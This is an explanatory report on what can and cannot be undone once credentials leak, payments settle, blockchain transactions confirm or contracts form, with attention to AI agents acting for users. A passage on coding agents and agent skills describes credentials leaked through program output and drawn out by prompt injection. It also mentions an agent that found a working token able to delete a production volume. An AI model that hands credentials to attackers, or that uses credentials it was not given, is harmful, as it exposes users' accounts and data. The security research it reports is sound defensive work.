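Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, made the first large measurement of secrets leaked on GitHub. They followed new commits for nearly six months and searched a snapshot of 13% of open-source repositories. They found secrets in more than 100,000 repositories, and thousands of new ones appeared every day. According to SC Magazine's *Paper leaked authentication secrets rampant across GitHub*, users who removed a secret within two weeks mostly did so in the first 24 hours, typically just by overwriting it with a new commit, which left the secret in the repository's history.

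The problem has since grown as GitHub has grown. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding secrets, counted 28.65 million new ones in public commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Public commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

Several groups have tested whether leaked credentials still work. GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid when it found them in 2022. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) retested AWS keys that had surfaced in public since August 2022. Demir and colleagues searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, which had been exposed for an average of 12 months. They then emailed the owners and checked the credentials every day for two weeks, and once more after about six months.

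| Test | Credentials retested | Still working |
|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian, January 2026 | Secrets valid in 2022 | 64% |
| Truffle Security, August 2026 | 10,616 AWS keys | 88% |
| Demir and colleagues, 14 days after notice | 1,175 website credentials | 74% |
| Demir and colleagues, about six months after notice | The same credentials | 56% |

These percentages describe different groups of credentials, and the first covers only secrets that GitGuardian can test automatically. Many of the working keys may be worth little. Among the accounts whose spending Truffle Security could see, the median spending for July 2026 was three cents, which suggests that the typical account was an abandoned experiment. But 768 of the keys gave full control of a company's account.

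The website study is the most useful for judging how owners respond to a warning. Within 14 days, the number of credentials visible on the websites fell by 50%, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%. Some owners may have considered the credentials harmless or found them too costly to replace. Others probably thought removing a key from the page was enough, although anyone who had saved the page could still use the key.

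### What revocation leaves in place

Revoking a leaked credential can stop a thief from reading more data, but it cannot recover what the thief has already read. In 2016, attackers used an AWS key from code on GitHub to copy the private data of 57 million Uber users.

A thief can also use one credential to create others. The exposed CISA key that Ayrey found would have let an attacker add new keys for deploying code and connect their own machines to the agency's build system. Revoking only the original key would leave the new keys and machines in place. Damage can spread further through the software supply chain. Of the 119 working GitHub tokens that Demir and colleagues found, 20 could publish software packages. Revoking a stolen token does not remove a malicious package from computers that have already installed it.

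According to Quinn's analysis of the AWS quarantine, a thief with a quarantined key could fill the victim's storage with files and set a retention period that nobody, including AWS staff, can shorten. The only way to remove the files early would be to delete the whole account.

Leaked signing keys are difficult to revoke because each device that accepts them has to be changed, and those devices may be in people's homes. A manufacturer signs its updates with a private key, and each device checks them with the matching public key. If the private key leaks, the manufacturer can switch to a new one, but a device will keep accepting anything signed with the old key until it is updated to reject it. In 2023 criminals published files stolen from the computer maker MSI, including keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's firmware as it starts. An update cannot make the affected computers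 reject those keys, because Boot Guard relies on a value that the manufacturer burns permanently into the hardware.

Biometric data has a similar problem, except that the owner can't replace it. Hackers took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management in a breach disclosed in 2015. A building can stop accepting fingerprints at its doors, but other systems may still rely on the stolen prints. A date of birth is just as permanent, so a bank that uses it to identify callers relies on a credential that nobody can revoke.

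### Secrets exposed by coding agents

GitGuardian reported that 3.2% of commits made with Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025 contained secrets, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The agent did not necessarily cause the difference. People may use Claude Code for different kinds of projects, such as new ones that need many keys, and GitGuardian stresses that developers still decide what to accept and push.

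*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. The researchers sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and ran the 3,156 most suspicious ones in isolated test environments with fake credentials. They ran each of these three times on an ordinary task and three times with a prompt injection in the material it processed. After reviewing the results by hand, the researchers concluded that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious and the other 437 leaked credentials through carelessness.

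The most common careless mistake, printing a credential while the program was running, accounted for 1,007 of 1,371 problems. Programmers often print values to find errors, which may do little harm on their own computers. But agent software passes a program's output to the language model, which can then repeat the credential in a report or, after a prompt injection, give it to an attacker. Chen and colleagues classed 466 of the 520 skills as exploitable. For most of them, this meant that a credential had reached the program's output, which is a serious weakness but doesn't mean that a stranger had obtained it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that scans of repositories can miss such leaks because the output may never be saved in a file.

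Of the 437 careless skills, 107 had credentials written directly into their files, and some of these also printed them. About 72% of these cases showed signs of AI-assisted development, but many developers use AI, so the figure would be more informative alongside the same percentage for skills without leaks. After the researchers reported the problem, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases. However, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent forks, and only revoking them could make them harmless.

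The usual way of connecting agents to tools adds to the risk. Many tools use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that provide tools to agents, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue short-lived tokens with limited permissions. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them still valid, and noted that popular setup guides often include instructions to put keys in these files.

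A credential that expires after an hour limits the damage even if nobody notices the leak, and one with narrow permissions limits what a thief or a mistaken agent can do. The token that the PocketOS agent found still worked and could delete a production volume. A separate program, called a broker, can also hold the key and add it to approved requests, so that the agent never sees it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* lists this approach among the open research problems. A broker can keep an agent from publishing a key, but the service will still carry out a harmful request if the broker approves it.

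## Payments and settlement finality

Revoking a leaked card number prevents further purchases but does not recover money already spent. A user has the same problem when an agent pays the wrong person or buys the wrong thing. How easily the user can get the money back depends largely on the payment system and how far the payment has progressed.

### From authorisation to settlement

Suppose an agent buys running shoes for $80 with its user's credit card. The payment goes through three stages:

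1. Authorisation: the shop's bank asks the user's bank, through a card network such as Visa, to approve the purchase. The user's bank approves it and sets aside $80 of the user's credit. No money has moved yet.
2. Clearing: when the shoes ship, the shop's bank submits the final amount, and the network works out how much each bank owes the others.
3. Settlement: the banks pay one another, usually within a day or two.

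If the shop cancels the order before the payment clears, the user's bank releases the $80 and the charge never takes effect, which comes close to restoration. After clearing, the shop has to compensate the user with a refund, which is a second payment in the opposite direction.

Settlement is final when no bank can take the money back under the system's rules. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) define final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer" of an asset, or the discharge of an obligation. They require it by the end of the day the payment is due, because settling the next day creates risk for everyone waiting for the money.

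### Why banks want finality

Suppose Bank A pays Bank B $100 million in the morning. B uses the money to pay C, and C uses it to pay D. B and C each have only $20 million of their own to spare. At 1 pm, A goes bankrupt.

If A's liquidator could reverse the first payment, B would have to return $100 million and would be $80 million short. B could recover the money only by reversing its payment to C. C would then have to reverse its payment to D, which may already have paid the money out to customers. If the payments are final, all three payments stand, and the loss falls on A's remaining creditors.

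Finality protects a bank only after the payment it is owed becomes final, as the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt showed. Herstatt was a small bank in Cologne that traded foreign currency. On 26 June 1974, several banks paid it Deutschmarks in Germany and expected dollars in New York later the same day. German supervisors closed Herstatt at 10:30 am New York time, after the German payment system had shut for the day. Its bank in New York then stopped all dollar payments from Herstatt's account. The other banks' Deutschmark payments were final, and they were left with only bankruptcy claims for the dollars they were owed.

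The banks would have been safe if neither payment could become final without the other. Since 2002, a specialised institution called CLS has settled many currency trades this way. For payments in a single currency, many central banks run systems that settle each large payment individually and immediately, so the receiving bank no longer risks the sender failing before the end of the day.

Some countries used to backdate a bank's bankruptcy to the start of the day, which cancelled payments the bank had already made that morning. The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 ended this for the payment systems it covers. A transfer order that enters one of these systems before insolvency proceedings open against the sender remains binding. Each system's rules set the moment after which nobody can revoke an order.

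The directive allows mistakes to be corrected outside the system. Under its preamble, a payer may still use any legal right to recover money, for example after fraud or a technical error, as long as this does not revoke the order or unwind the calculation of what the banks owe each other. The payer can sue the recipient, who may have to return the money, but the original payment is not reversed.

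### When a payment becomes irrevocable

Payment rules are more generous to payers when the payee starts the payment. In a card payment or direct debit, the payee requests the money, so payers need a way to object to requests they never agreed to. The payer orders a wire or instant payment, and the rules generally treat it as intended.

| Payment | When the payer loses the right to stop it | Main remedy afterwards |
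|---|---|---|
| Credit or debit card | Usually at authorisation, although the shop can still cancel | Refund from the shop, or a chargeback |
| Euro direct debit, consumer | End of the business day before the debit | Refund on request for 8 weeks, or 13 months if unauthorised |
| US wire under UCC Article 4A | When the bank receiving the order accepts it | Cancellation if the bank agrees, or a claim against the recipient |
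| FedNow and RTP (US) | When the payer's bank sends it | Request for return, which may fail |
| SEPA Instant (euro) | When the payer's bank receives the order | Recall request, which may fail |
| Faster Payments (UK) | When the payer's bank sends it | Request for return, or reimbursement for fraud |
| Pix (Brazil) | At settlement, within seconds | Voluntary return, or the special return mechanism for fraud and bank errors |

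A chargeback starts when a cardholder complains to their bank. Visa allows 120 days to do this for most kinds of dispute. The cardholder's bank sends the dispute to the shop's bank, which normally takes the money from the shop. The shop can contest this, for instance with proof of delivery, and if the two banks still disagree, the card network decides. A chargeback is a new claim in the opposite direction, because the original settlement between the banks was final. If the shop has gone out of business, its bank usually bears the loss.

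Consumers have even stronger rights over direct debits. Under the euro scheme they can claim a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason, and the British guarantee against mistaken debits has no time limit. The refund does not cancel the debt, so a customer who reclaims a correct electricity payment still owes the electricity company.

In the United States, wire transfers are governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that the states have adopted. A sender can cancel a payment order if the bank receives notice in time to act before accepting the order. After that, the sender normally needs the bank's agreement. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the order, it can be cancelled only if that bank agrees and the order was unauthorised or the sender made certain mistakes, such as paying twice, paying the wrong person or paying too much. The recipient's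 bank may then recover the money from the recipient if the law on mistaken payments allows it. Consumers who send money abroad from the US can usually cancel free of charge within 30 minutes if the recipient has not yet received the money.

Instant payments leave almost no time to notice a mistake. A euro instant payment must arrive within ten seconds, at any hour. The sums can also be large. In the United States, RTP, run by a company owned by large banks, and FedNow, run by the Federal Reserve, both raised their limits to $10 million per payment in 2025. The euro scheme removed its €100,000 limit in October 2025, and the UK's Faster Payments allows up to £1 million. Banks often set lower limits for their customers, as they do on Brazil's Pix, and an operator can ask for an even lower limit on the account an agent uses.

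When a thief pays from a consumer's account, the consumer can usually get a refund from the bank, although the protection is weaker for US wires.

### Recovering money after an instant payment

A bank can ask the recipient's bank to return an instant payment, but the recipient may refuse or may have emptied the account. Britain and Brazil have each added a remedy for fraud, while the EU has focused on detecting wrong recipients before the payment is made.

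Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into sending money by Faster Payments, up to £85,000 per claim. The payer's bank normally has five business days to pay and then collects half from the recipient's bank. It can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, banks reimbursed 86% of the money lost in covered cases in the first three months. The criminal may still have the money after the banks reimburse the victim.

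An agent that types the wrong account number has not been defrauded, so this rule would not help its user. It is less clear whether the rule would help if a scammer tricked the agent with a prompt injection, because its drafters were thinking of people being deceived.

British banks can also hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The payment is easy to stop during the hold because the money has not left the payer's bank.

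Brazil's Pix payment system has a special return mechanism for recovering money lost to fraud. Victims have 80 days to report the fraud. The recipient's bank then blocks whatever is left in the account, and the two banks decide whether to return it. The mechanism also covers bank errors, but not disputes over goods or payments that the payer sent to the wrong recipient by mistake. Victims have typically recovered less than a tenth of the money they claimed, mainly because criminals moved it to other accounts within minutes. The original mechanism could reach only the first account, but since February 2026 banks have had to trace the money through later ones too. This should raise the recovery rate if the criminals have not withdrawn the money.

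Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number before the payer approves a transfer. The payer learns whether the two match fully, nearly or not at all, and can pay anyway. The check catches a mistyped account number or a forged invoice that names a real supplier but gives a criminal's account. It does not catch a duplicate payment, a wrong amount or a criminal who uses their own name. Companies that submit many payments as a batch can opt out of the check, and an agent that pays a company's invoices might well work that way.

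### Citibank and the Revlon lenders

On 11 August 2020, Citibank, which handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent them about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the loan.

Citibank's software could make the interest payment only if staff entered it as a repayment of the whole loan and directed the principal to an internal account. This required filling in three fields, but the staff filled in only one. Three people checked the transaction, and all thought one field was enough. The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount, and the staff expected the interest to leave.

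Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but ten investment firms kept about $500 million. The wires were final, so Citibank sued.

New York law generally requires people to return money they received by mistake, but a creditor can keep money it is owed if it did not know of the mistake and did nothing to cause it. In February 2021, a federal judge ruled that this exception let Revlon's lenders keep money that Citibank had sent them by accident. They had received exactly what Revlon owed them, and the judge accepted that they had believed the payment was intentional, because it seemed hardly credible that a bank like Citibank would send almost a billion dollars by mistake.

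An appeals court overturned the judgment in September 2022. The loan was not due until 2023, and the court held that the exception covers only debts that are already payable. It also found that the lenders should have asked questions, because Revlon was in financial trouble and nobody had given them the usual notice of early repayment.

Citibank got its money back, but it took more than two years, and Revlon went bankrupt before then. If the loan had been due and the lenders had had no reason to suspect a mistake, Citibank would probably have lost. Recovering a mistaken wire may therefore depend on what the recipient was owed and knew, and an agent often has no way to find out either before sending a payment.

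### Whether the user authorised the agent's purchase

Most legal protection for card and account holders turns on whether they authorised the payment. An agent with permission to shop can buy something its user never wanted, and American law deals with this differently depending on how the agent paid. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's summary, compares three sets of rules:

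- For transfers from a consumer's bank account, Regulation E treats a payment as authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent went beyond its instructions.
- For consumer credit cards, Regulation Z treats a payment as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. But the consumer can still dispute goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed.
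- For wires and commercial payment orders, a customer is generally bound if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, from the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Under Regulation E, the consumer may have no right to dispute the payment. Goodwin considers the legal position between users and their banks largely settled, whereas FBT Gibbons describes a gap that no regulator has addressed. On either view, letting an agent pay from a bank account is riskier for a consumer than giving it a credit card.

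The user may also have a claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin expects courts to decide these disputes case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Suppose an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user stated but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could argue that a usable connection was an implicit condition.

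### Card networks' rules for agents

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agents' purchases on 18 April 2026. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's core rules now require identity verification and a token for these purchases. Visa issues the token for the agent to use in place of the card number. Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents at that time, although the company had launched products for them.

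Under Visa's rules, as Goodwin describes them, a company that provides a shopping agent must register, verify the user's instruction, keep the agent within that instruction and preserve records. According to Visa's developer documentation, the user sets up a passkey, a login tied to their device, before approving a purchase instruction. If this fails, the agent normally cannot go ahead. In July 2026, Visa announced live purchases by agents at European merchants, each linked to a verified user and an explicit instruction.

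TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a blog post by a company that sells software for web agents, adds that providers must keep order confirmations for 120 days. It quotes a clause that makes cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". These duties make it easier to prove what the user asked for and what the agent bought, but they do not give the user a right to return a poor purchase.

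Visa's dispute categories cover fraud, authorisation problems, processing errors and complaints about goods or services, such as an item that never arrived or did not match its description. Visa's *Dispute Management Guidelines*, an older guide for merchants, explain each kind of dispute by what the merchant may have done or failed to do. If an agent buys shoes that its user dislikes, and they arrive on time and as described, the merchant has done nothing wrong. TinyFish found no code for agents' purchases in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides, and noted in a later post that no code covers a good product that was poorly chosen.

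A new chargeback code might be unfair, because a chargeback takes the money from the merchant. TinyFish's *Four Stories About the Same Purchase* reports that, under Visa's rulebook, the agent's provider has no role in authorisation, clearing or settlement. So the party most likely to know why the agent chose those shoes has no formal place in the dispute. Some users may also claim a delivery problem when they just regret the purchase. Goodwin warns that merchants with many chargebacks risk penalties or losing their payment processor, and that small merchants have little power to pass the cost on to the agent's provider.

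American Express plans to cover some of these losses. It announced the plan on 14 April 2026, when agents' purchases were still relatively uncommon (Fortune, 2026). Under the terms in *The next generation of commerce* (American Express, 2026), the company will protect holders of eligible US cards if a registered agent's purchase deviates from an instruction that the user authenticated and the agent sent to the company. The user must first try to return the item where possible. The cover includes the full price and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the error.

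The plan excludes instructions that nobody can verify, such as a request for the "best" product. A user who asked for trail running shoes and got road shoes would probably have a claim, but the passenger with the one-hour connection probably would not, unless the instruction had set a minimum connection time. Precise instructions help the agent choose correctly and give the user a basis for a claim if it doesn't.

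These protections apply only when the agent pays by card. FBT Gibbons points out that some new systems let agents pay automatically, with no right to a chargeback, in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value). If a shop accepts both, an agent that chooses the cheaper or faster method may give up its user's main remedy without the user knowing. An operator can prevent this by restricting the agent to cards, at least for purchases from unfamiliar sellers.

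## Blockchain transactions and their rare reversals

An agent that pays in cryptocurrency may have no bank to ask for its user's money back. Most cryptocurrencies record payments on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers, called nodes, each copy and check. By design, usually nobody has the job of correcting it. Nakamoto, who proposed the first blockchain in the paper *Bitcoin*, complained that banks cannot avoid mediating disputes, which raises costs and makes small payments impractical. People have nevertheless reversed blockchain transactions a few times, mostly after large thefts.

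### Why old blocks are hard to change

To pay someone in bitcoin, the owner sends a signed transaction to the network's nodes. About every ten minutes, someone gathers recent transactions into a block and adds it to the chain. Suppose block 100 contains Alice's payment to a car dealer, and she wants the money back after collecting the car.

Every block includes a hash of the block before it. A hash is a short string computed from data, and changing the data even slightly produces a completely different hash. If Alice edits block 100, its hash no longer matches the one stored in block 101, and every node rejects the altered chain. She can put the new hash into block 101, but that changes block 101's hash, so she must also change block 102, and so on up to the latest block.

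Computing the hashes would take only a moment, so Bitcoin makes blocks hard to produce. A block is valid only if its hash is below a very small target number, so miners, who produce the blocks, have to try vast numbers of variations to find one that works. Alice would have to redo this work for block 100 and every later block while other miners kept extending the original chain. When nodes receive two valid chains, they follow the one that took more work, usually the longer one.

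Even if Alice won this race, she could not take other people's coins, because she could not forge their signatures. She could only replace her own payment with one that sends the same coins elsewhere, called a double spend.

### Probabilistic finality in Bitcoin

Suppose Alice controls a share q of the computing power, and honest miners control the rest, p = 1 − q. The dealer hands over the car once z more blocks have followed the one with the payment. These are called confirmations, though many wallets also count the payment's own block. Meanwhile, Alice secretly mines a rival chain without the payment. Nakamoto calculated the chance that this chain ever catches up in two steps:

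1. While the honest miners find z blocks, Alice finds λ = z × q/p blocks on average. The actual number, k, varies by luck according to a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting random events.
2. If Alice is then z − k blocks behind, the chance of ever drawing level is (q/p)^(z−k). If she is already level or ahead, Nakamoto counts the attack as a success.

Adding up all the possibilities gives:

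P = 1 − Σ (from k = 0 to z) of [λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!] × [1 − (q/p)^(z−k)]

With 10% of the computing power and one confirmation, λ is 0.11. There is an 89.5% chance that Alice has found no block yet, in which case she still catches up one time in nine. In the other 10.5% of cases she is already level. In total, the attack succeeds about 20% of the time. More confirmations lower the risk quickly, but much less so against a stronger attacker:

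| Confirmations (z) | Attacker with 10% of computing power | Attacker with 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 62.8% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 32.5% |
| 6 | 0.024% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 0.00012% | 4.2% |

Six confirmations take about an hour. The dealer would have to wait for 24 confirmations, or about four hours, to get the risk from a 30% attacker below 0.1%. The formula also slightly underestimates the risk, because it assumes honest miners find their blocks in exactly the expected time. Without that assumption, the risk at six confirmations is 0.059% from the weaker attacker and 15.6% from the stronger one. An attacker with half the computing power or more will eventually catch up however long the dealer waits.

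Unlike bank payment systems, Bitcoin has no rule that makes a payment final at a particular moment. Recipients decide how long to wait before treating a payment as settled, depending on how much risk of reversal they will accept. A café can reasonably wait less time than a car dealer.

### Economic finality in Ethereum

Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, replaced mining with proof of stake in 2022. Its validators deposit ether, the network's currency, and vote on which blocks are valid. They vote on checkpoints, which are about six and a half minutes apart. A checkpoint becomes final when both it and the next checkpoint get votes from validators holding two-thirds of the deposits. This normally takes roughly 13 minutes, according to Chainstack, which runs blockchain nodes.

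To replace a final checkpoint, attackers would need two-thirds of the votes for a conflicting one. Any two groups that each hold two-thirds of the deposits must share at least a third of all deposits, so validators holding at least that much must have voted for both checkpoints. Because validators sign their votes, the violation is easy to prove, and the software then destroys the deposits of those responsible. Edgington puts this loss at almost 13 million ether, which would be worth about $20 billion at early December 2026 prices. If fewer than a third of validators are hostile, they can't produce a second final history.

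Attackers with a third of the deposits could still prevent new blocks from becoming final by refusing to vote for them. *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a guide on Ethereum's website, describes a defence called the inactivity leak, which gradually shrinks the deposits of validators who don't vote until the others hold two-thirds of the total again.

Both kinds of finality protect against attackers who break the rules, but the people who run a network can still agree to change the rules.

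### Bitcoin's overflow bug

On 15 August 2010, someone used a bug in Bitcoin's software to create more than 184 billion bitcoins, nearly 9,000 times as many as should ever exist. The transaction paid out two amounts so large that their sum exceeded the largest value the software could store and wrapped around to a negative number. Because this negative total was less than the money going in, the software accepted the transaction.

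Nakamoto warned users not to trust any transaction from that block onwards, as Bitcoin Institute's *Bitcoin v0.3.10* (2010) records. A corrected version of the software appeared within five hours of the discovery, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*. The new version rejected the bad block, so miners who installed it began a new chain from the block before. Miners still running the old software continued the bad chain until the new one overtook it, 53 blocks after the bug first appeared. The old software then switched to the new chain, because it also followed the chain with more work.

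This restored the earlier state almost exactly. The false bitcoins disappeared, and the half bitcoin the attacker had spent to create them returned to where it had been. But Bitcoin was then a small experiment, and few people had exchanged anything valuable for coins in the discarded blocks. Nobody had a good reason to defend the transaction either, because it broke the supply limit that the currency depended on.

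### The DAO and the split of Ethereum

The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract, a program that is stored on a blockchain and can hold money. In 2016 it raised 12.7 million ether, 14% of all the ether in existence, from about 11,000 investors, according to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*. On 17 June an attacker took 3.6 million ether, then worth about $60 million. The contract sent a withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance, so the attacker's program could withdraw the same money again before the first request had finished.

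Every transaction in the attack followed Ethereum's rules, so there was no invalid block to reject. But The DAO's code prevented the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave others time to undo the theft. Volunteers used the same bug to move much of the remaining money to safety. Developers planned to freeze the stolen ether, but dropped the plan when researchers found that it would make the network easy to overload.

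They then proposed a hard fork, a change of rules that older software does not accept. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, set out the plan:

1. The new software contained a list of The DAO's accounts and the accounts split off from it, including the attacker's.
2. At block 1,920,000, it moved all the ether in those accounts to a recovery contract.
3. Investors could then exchange every 100 of their DAO tokens for one ether.

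The fork erased no earlier blocks, although Fortune (2016) described it as a full rollback. The theft is still in the ledger, followed by a transfer that no owner signed. Other users' transactions from the month between the theft and the fork, which a rollback would have undone, also stayed in place.

Supporters of the reversal argued that leaving one thief with about 4% of all ether would damage a young network, and that its users were entitled to change the rules together. Opponents replied that investors had agreed to be bound by the contract's code, including its bugs. They also feared that taking back money once would bring pressure to do it again, perhaps from governments. Wilcke, an Ethereum developer, wrote that there was no right decision. The software's default setting followed a vote that was weighted by each voter's ether and represented only a small share of all ether.

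*Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that the fork went ahead on 20 July 2016 with about 85% of miners and moved about 12 million ether. Some of those who disagreed continued the original chain under the name Ethereum Classic. Their "Declaration of Independence" promised a blockchain free from third-party interference. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now had coins on both chains. The attacker kept the stolen coins on Ethereum Classic, so the fork undid the theft only for people who accepted the new chain.

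Ethereum Classic still exists, but its transactions have not always been permanent, despite its policy against reversing them. In August 2020, attackers rewrote thousands of its blocks and double-spent millions of dollars. Most miners had left for the main chain, so renting enough computing power to overpower those who remained was comparatively cheap.

The stream of reversals that people had feared did not follow on Ethereum. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed a shared program that hundreds of digital wallets depended on, locking up about 514,000 ether. The following year, voters rejected a fork to release the money, even though its owners were known and there was no thief to take it back from.

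### Rewinding a busy network

In February 2025 hackers took about 400,000 ether, worth roughly $1.5 billion, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Some prominent industry figures called for rolling back Ethereum, but developers refused for practical as well as principled reasons. The hackers could move the ether at once, whereas The DAO's attacker had to wait. By then Ethereum also carried large numbers of loans, trades and transfers to other blockchains, and a rollback would have undone one side of many of these deals.

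Flow, a smaller blockchain, faced the same problem after a $3.9 million theft in December 2025. According to Particle.news' *Flow Abandons Rollback After $3.9M Exploit, Starts Phased Recovery*, it planned a rewind but dropped the plan when companies running bridges, which move tokens between blockchains, warned of doubled balances. Suppose a user moves 1,000 tokens from Flow to Ethereum. The bridge locks the tokens on Flow and issues 1,000 substitutes on Ethereum. If Flow is then rewound to before the transfer, the user gets the original tokens back and keeps the substitutes. Someone who moved tokens in the other direction could lose both. Instead of rewinding, Flow kept its history, restricted the accounts involved and destroyed the counterfeit tokens.

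Cronos, a blockchain linked to the exchange Crypto.com, reversed transactions after an attack on 30 August 2026. The attacker drove up the price of a rarely traded token about a hundredfold and borrowed $120.4 million against it. The Cronos team noticed about 36 minutes later. The network's validators halted the chain and discarded 10,961 blocks, or 1 hour and 54 minutes of transactions, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026).

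The rewind reversed $111.2 million of the loans, but also every unrelated transaction in those two hours. It could not recover $9.19 million that the attacker had already moved to other networks. A week later, Cronos was still working with exchanges and bridges to reconcile their records.

White explains in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that Cronos could act quickly because it has relatively few validators and Crypto.com controls many of them. Critics saw this as proof that the network was not really decentralised. Daodu (2026) argues in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* that Bitcoin and Ethereum are protected mainly by the difficulty of getting thousands of independent operators to agree. The number of operators is therefore a better guide to whether a network could be rewound than whether it is called a blockchain.

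### Freezing stolen funds

Validators can also stop a thief from spending stolen money without reversing past transactions. After hackers took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, in May 2025, Sui's validators refused to process transactions from the hackers' accounts. This froze about $163 million, according to Digital Money Box's *Blockchain security firm releases Cetus hack post-mortem report*. The hackers had already moved the other $60 million or so to Ethereum. The validators then voted to move the frozen money without the hackers' signatures so that Cetus could repay its users.

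In September 2026 the validators of another network, Cosmos Hub, paused it for about a day and moved 1.73 million of its ATOM tokens out of an attacker's wallet. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the attacker still got away with $1.8 million, again by moving it to Ethereum before the pause.

Arbitrum One, a network built on top of Ethereum, gives emergency powers to a 12-member Security Council. In April 2026 the council froze 30,766 ether, about $70 million, from the theft at a service called KelpDAO. Arbitrum One receives some of its instructions through a contract on Ethereum. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council altered that contract so that it could move the ether without the thieves' signature, sent the ether to a frozen address, and changed the contract back, all in a single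 step. This did not affect other users' transactions. The freeze also showed that the council could move anyone's money, and The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* reports a sharp split over whether the council should have intervened. Afterward, the thieves began converting money they still held on Ethereum into bitcoin, which no council can freeze.

After hackers robbed the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, the council used the same method to freeze 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens by the next morning. Returning them takes much longer because only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders can release them. Binance estimated that discussion, two votes and a waiting period would take about 49 days, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Binance also promised the council's members unlimited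 cover against legal claims. By December the vote had passed the minimum turnout of 150 million tokens, with 160.6 million in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

Stablecoins are easier to freeze because a single company issues each one. A stablecoin is usually a smart contract containing a list of accounts and balances. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can add an account to a blacklist, and the contract then rejects any transfer from it. The freeze is an ordinary transaction on the blockchain, so validators don't have to agree to anything unusual. Tether can also destroy the frozen coins and issue new ones to the victim. To avoid a freeze, thieves often exchange stablecoins for ether or bitcoin within minutes.

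After freezing an account, an issuer may want a court to decide who owns the money. Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an Abu Dhabi court ordered 18 firms, including Circle, to keep about $2.85 billion in tokens from the Binance theft frozen until a hearing. Some of the firms had wanted a formal legal basis before returning anything.

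An operator whose agent sends $500 to the wrong address can't expect this kind of help. Validators and councils stepped in when millions of dollars were at stake, usually within hours and against an obvious theft. A mistaken payment carries a valid signature from the right key, and often the operator can only ask the recipient to return it, if the recipient is known. The chances are better if the money went to a customer of an exchange, because exchanges keep customers' balances in their own databases and can change them without touching the blockchain. But they may have no right to do so. A Singapore court ruled against the exchange Quoine for reversing seven mistaken trades.

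## Contracts and other legal commitments

Legal commitments can be hard to undo even when the records are easy to change, because someone else has gained a right and may already have acted on it. Quoine learned this when it reversed trades on its own exchange.

Suppose a chair maker offers a furniture shop 1,000 chairs at $80 each. Until the shop accepts, the chair maker can usually withdraw the offer. At 9:00 the shop's agent accepts by email, which creates a contract. At 9:20 the chair maker orders the wood and turns away another customer. At 11:00 the shop's owner discovers that the agent should have ordered only 100 chairs.

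If each chair costs $60 to make, cutting the order to 100 would reduce the chair maker's profit by $18,000. A court would normally make the shop pay this, plus the cost of any wood the chair maker cannot use elsewhere. To pay less, the owner needs the chair maker's agreement, a cancellation clause, a court willing to set the contract aside, or a statute that lets buyers withdraw.

### Why the agent's order binds the shop

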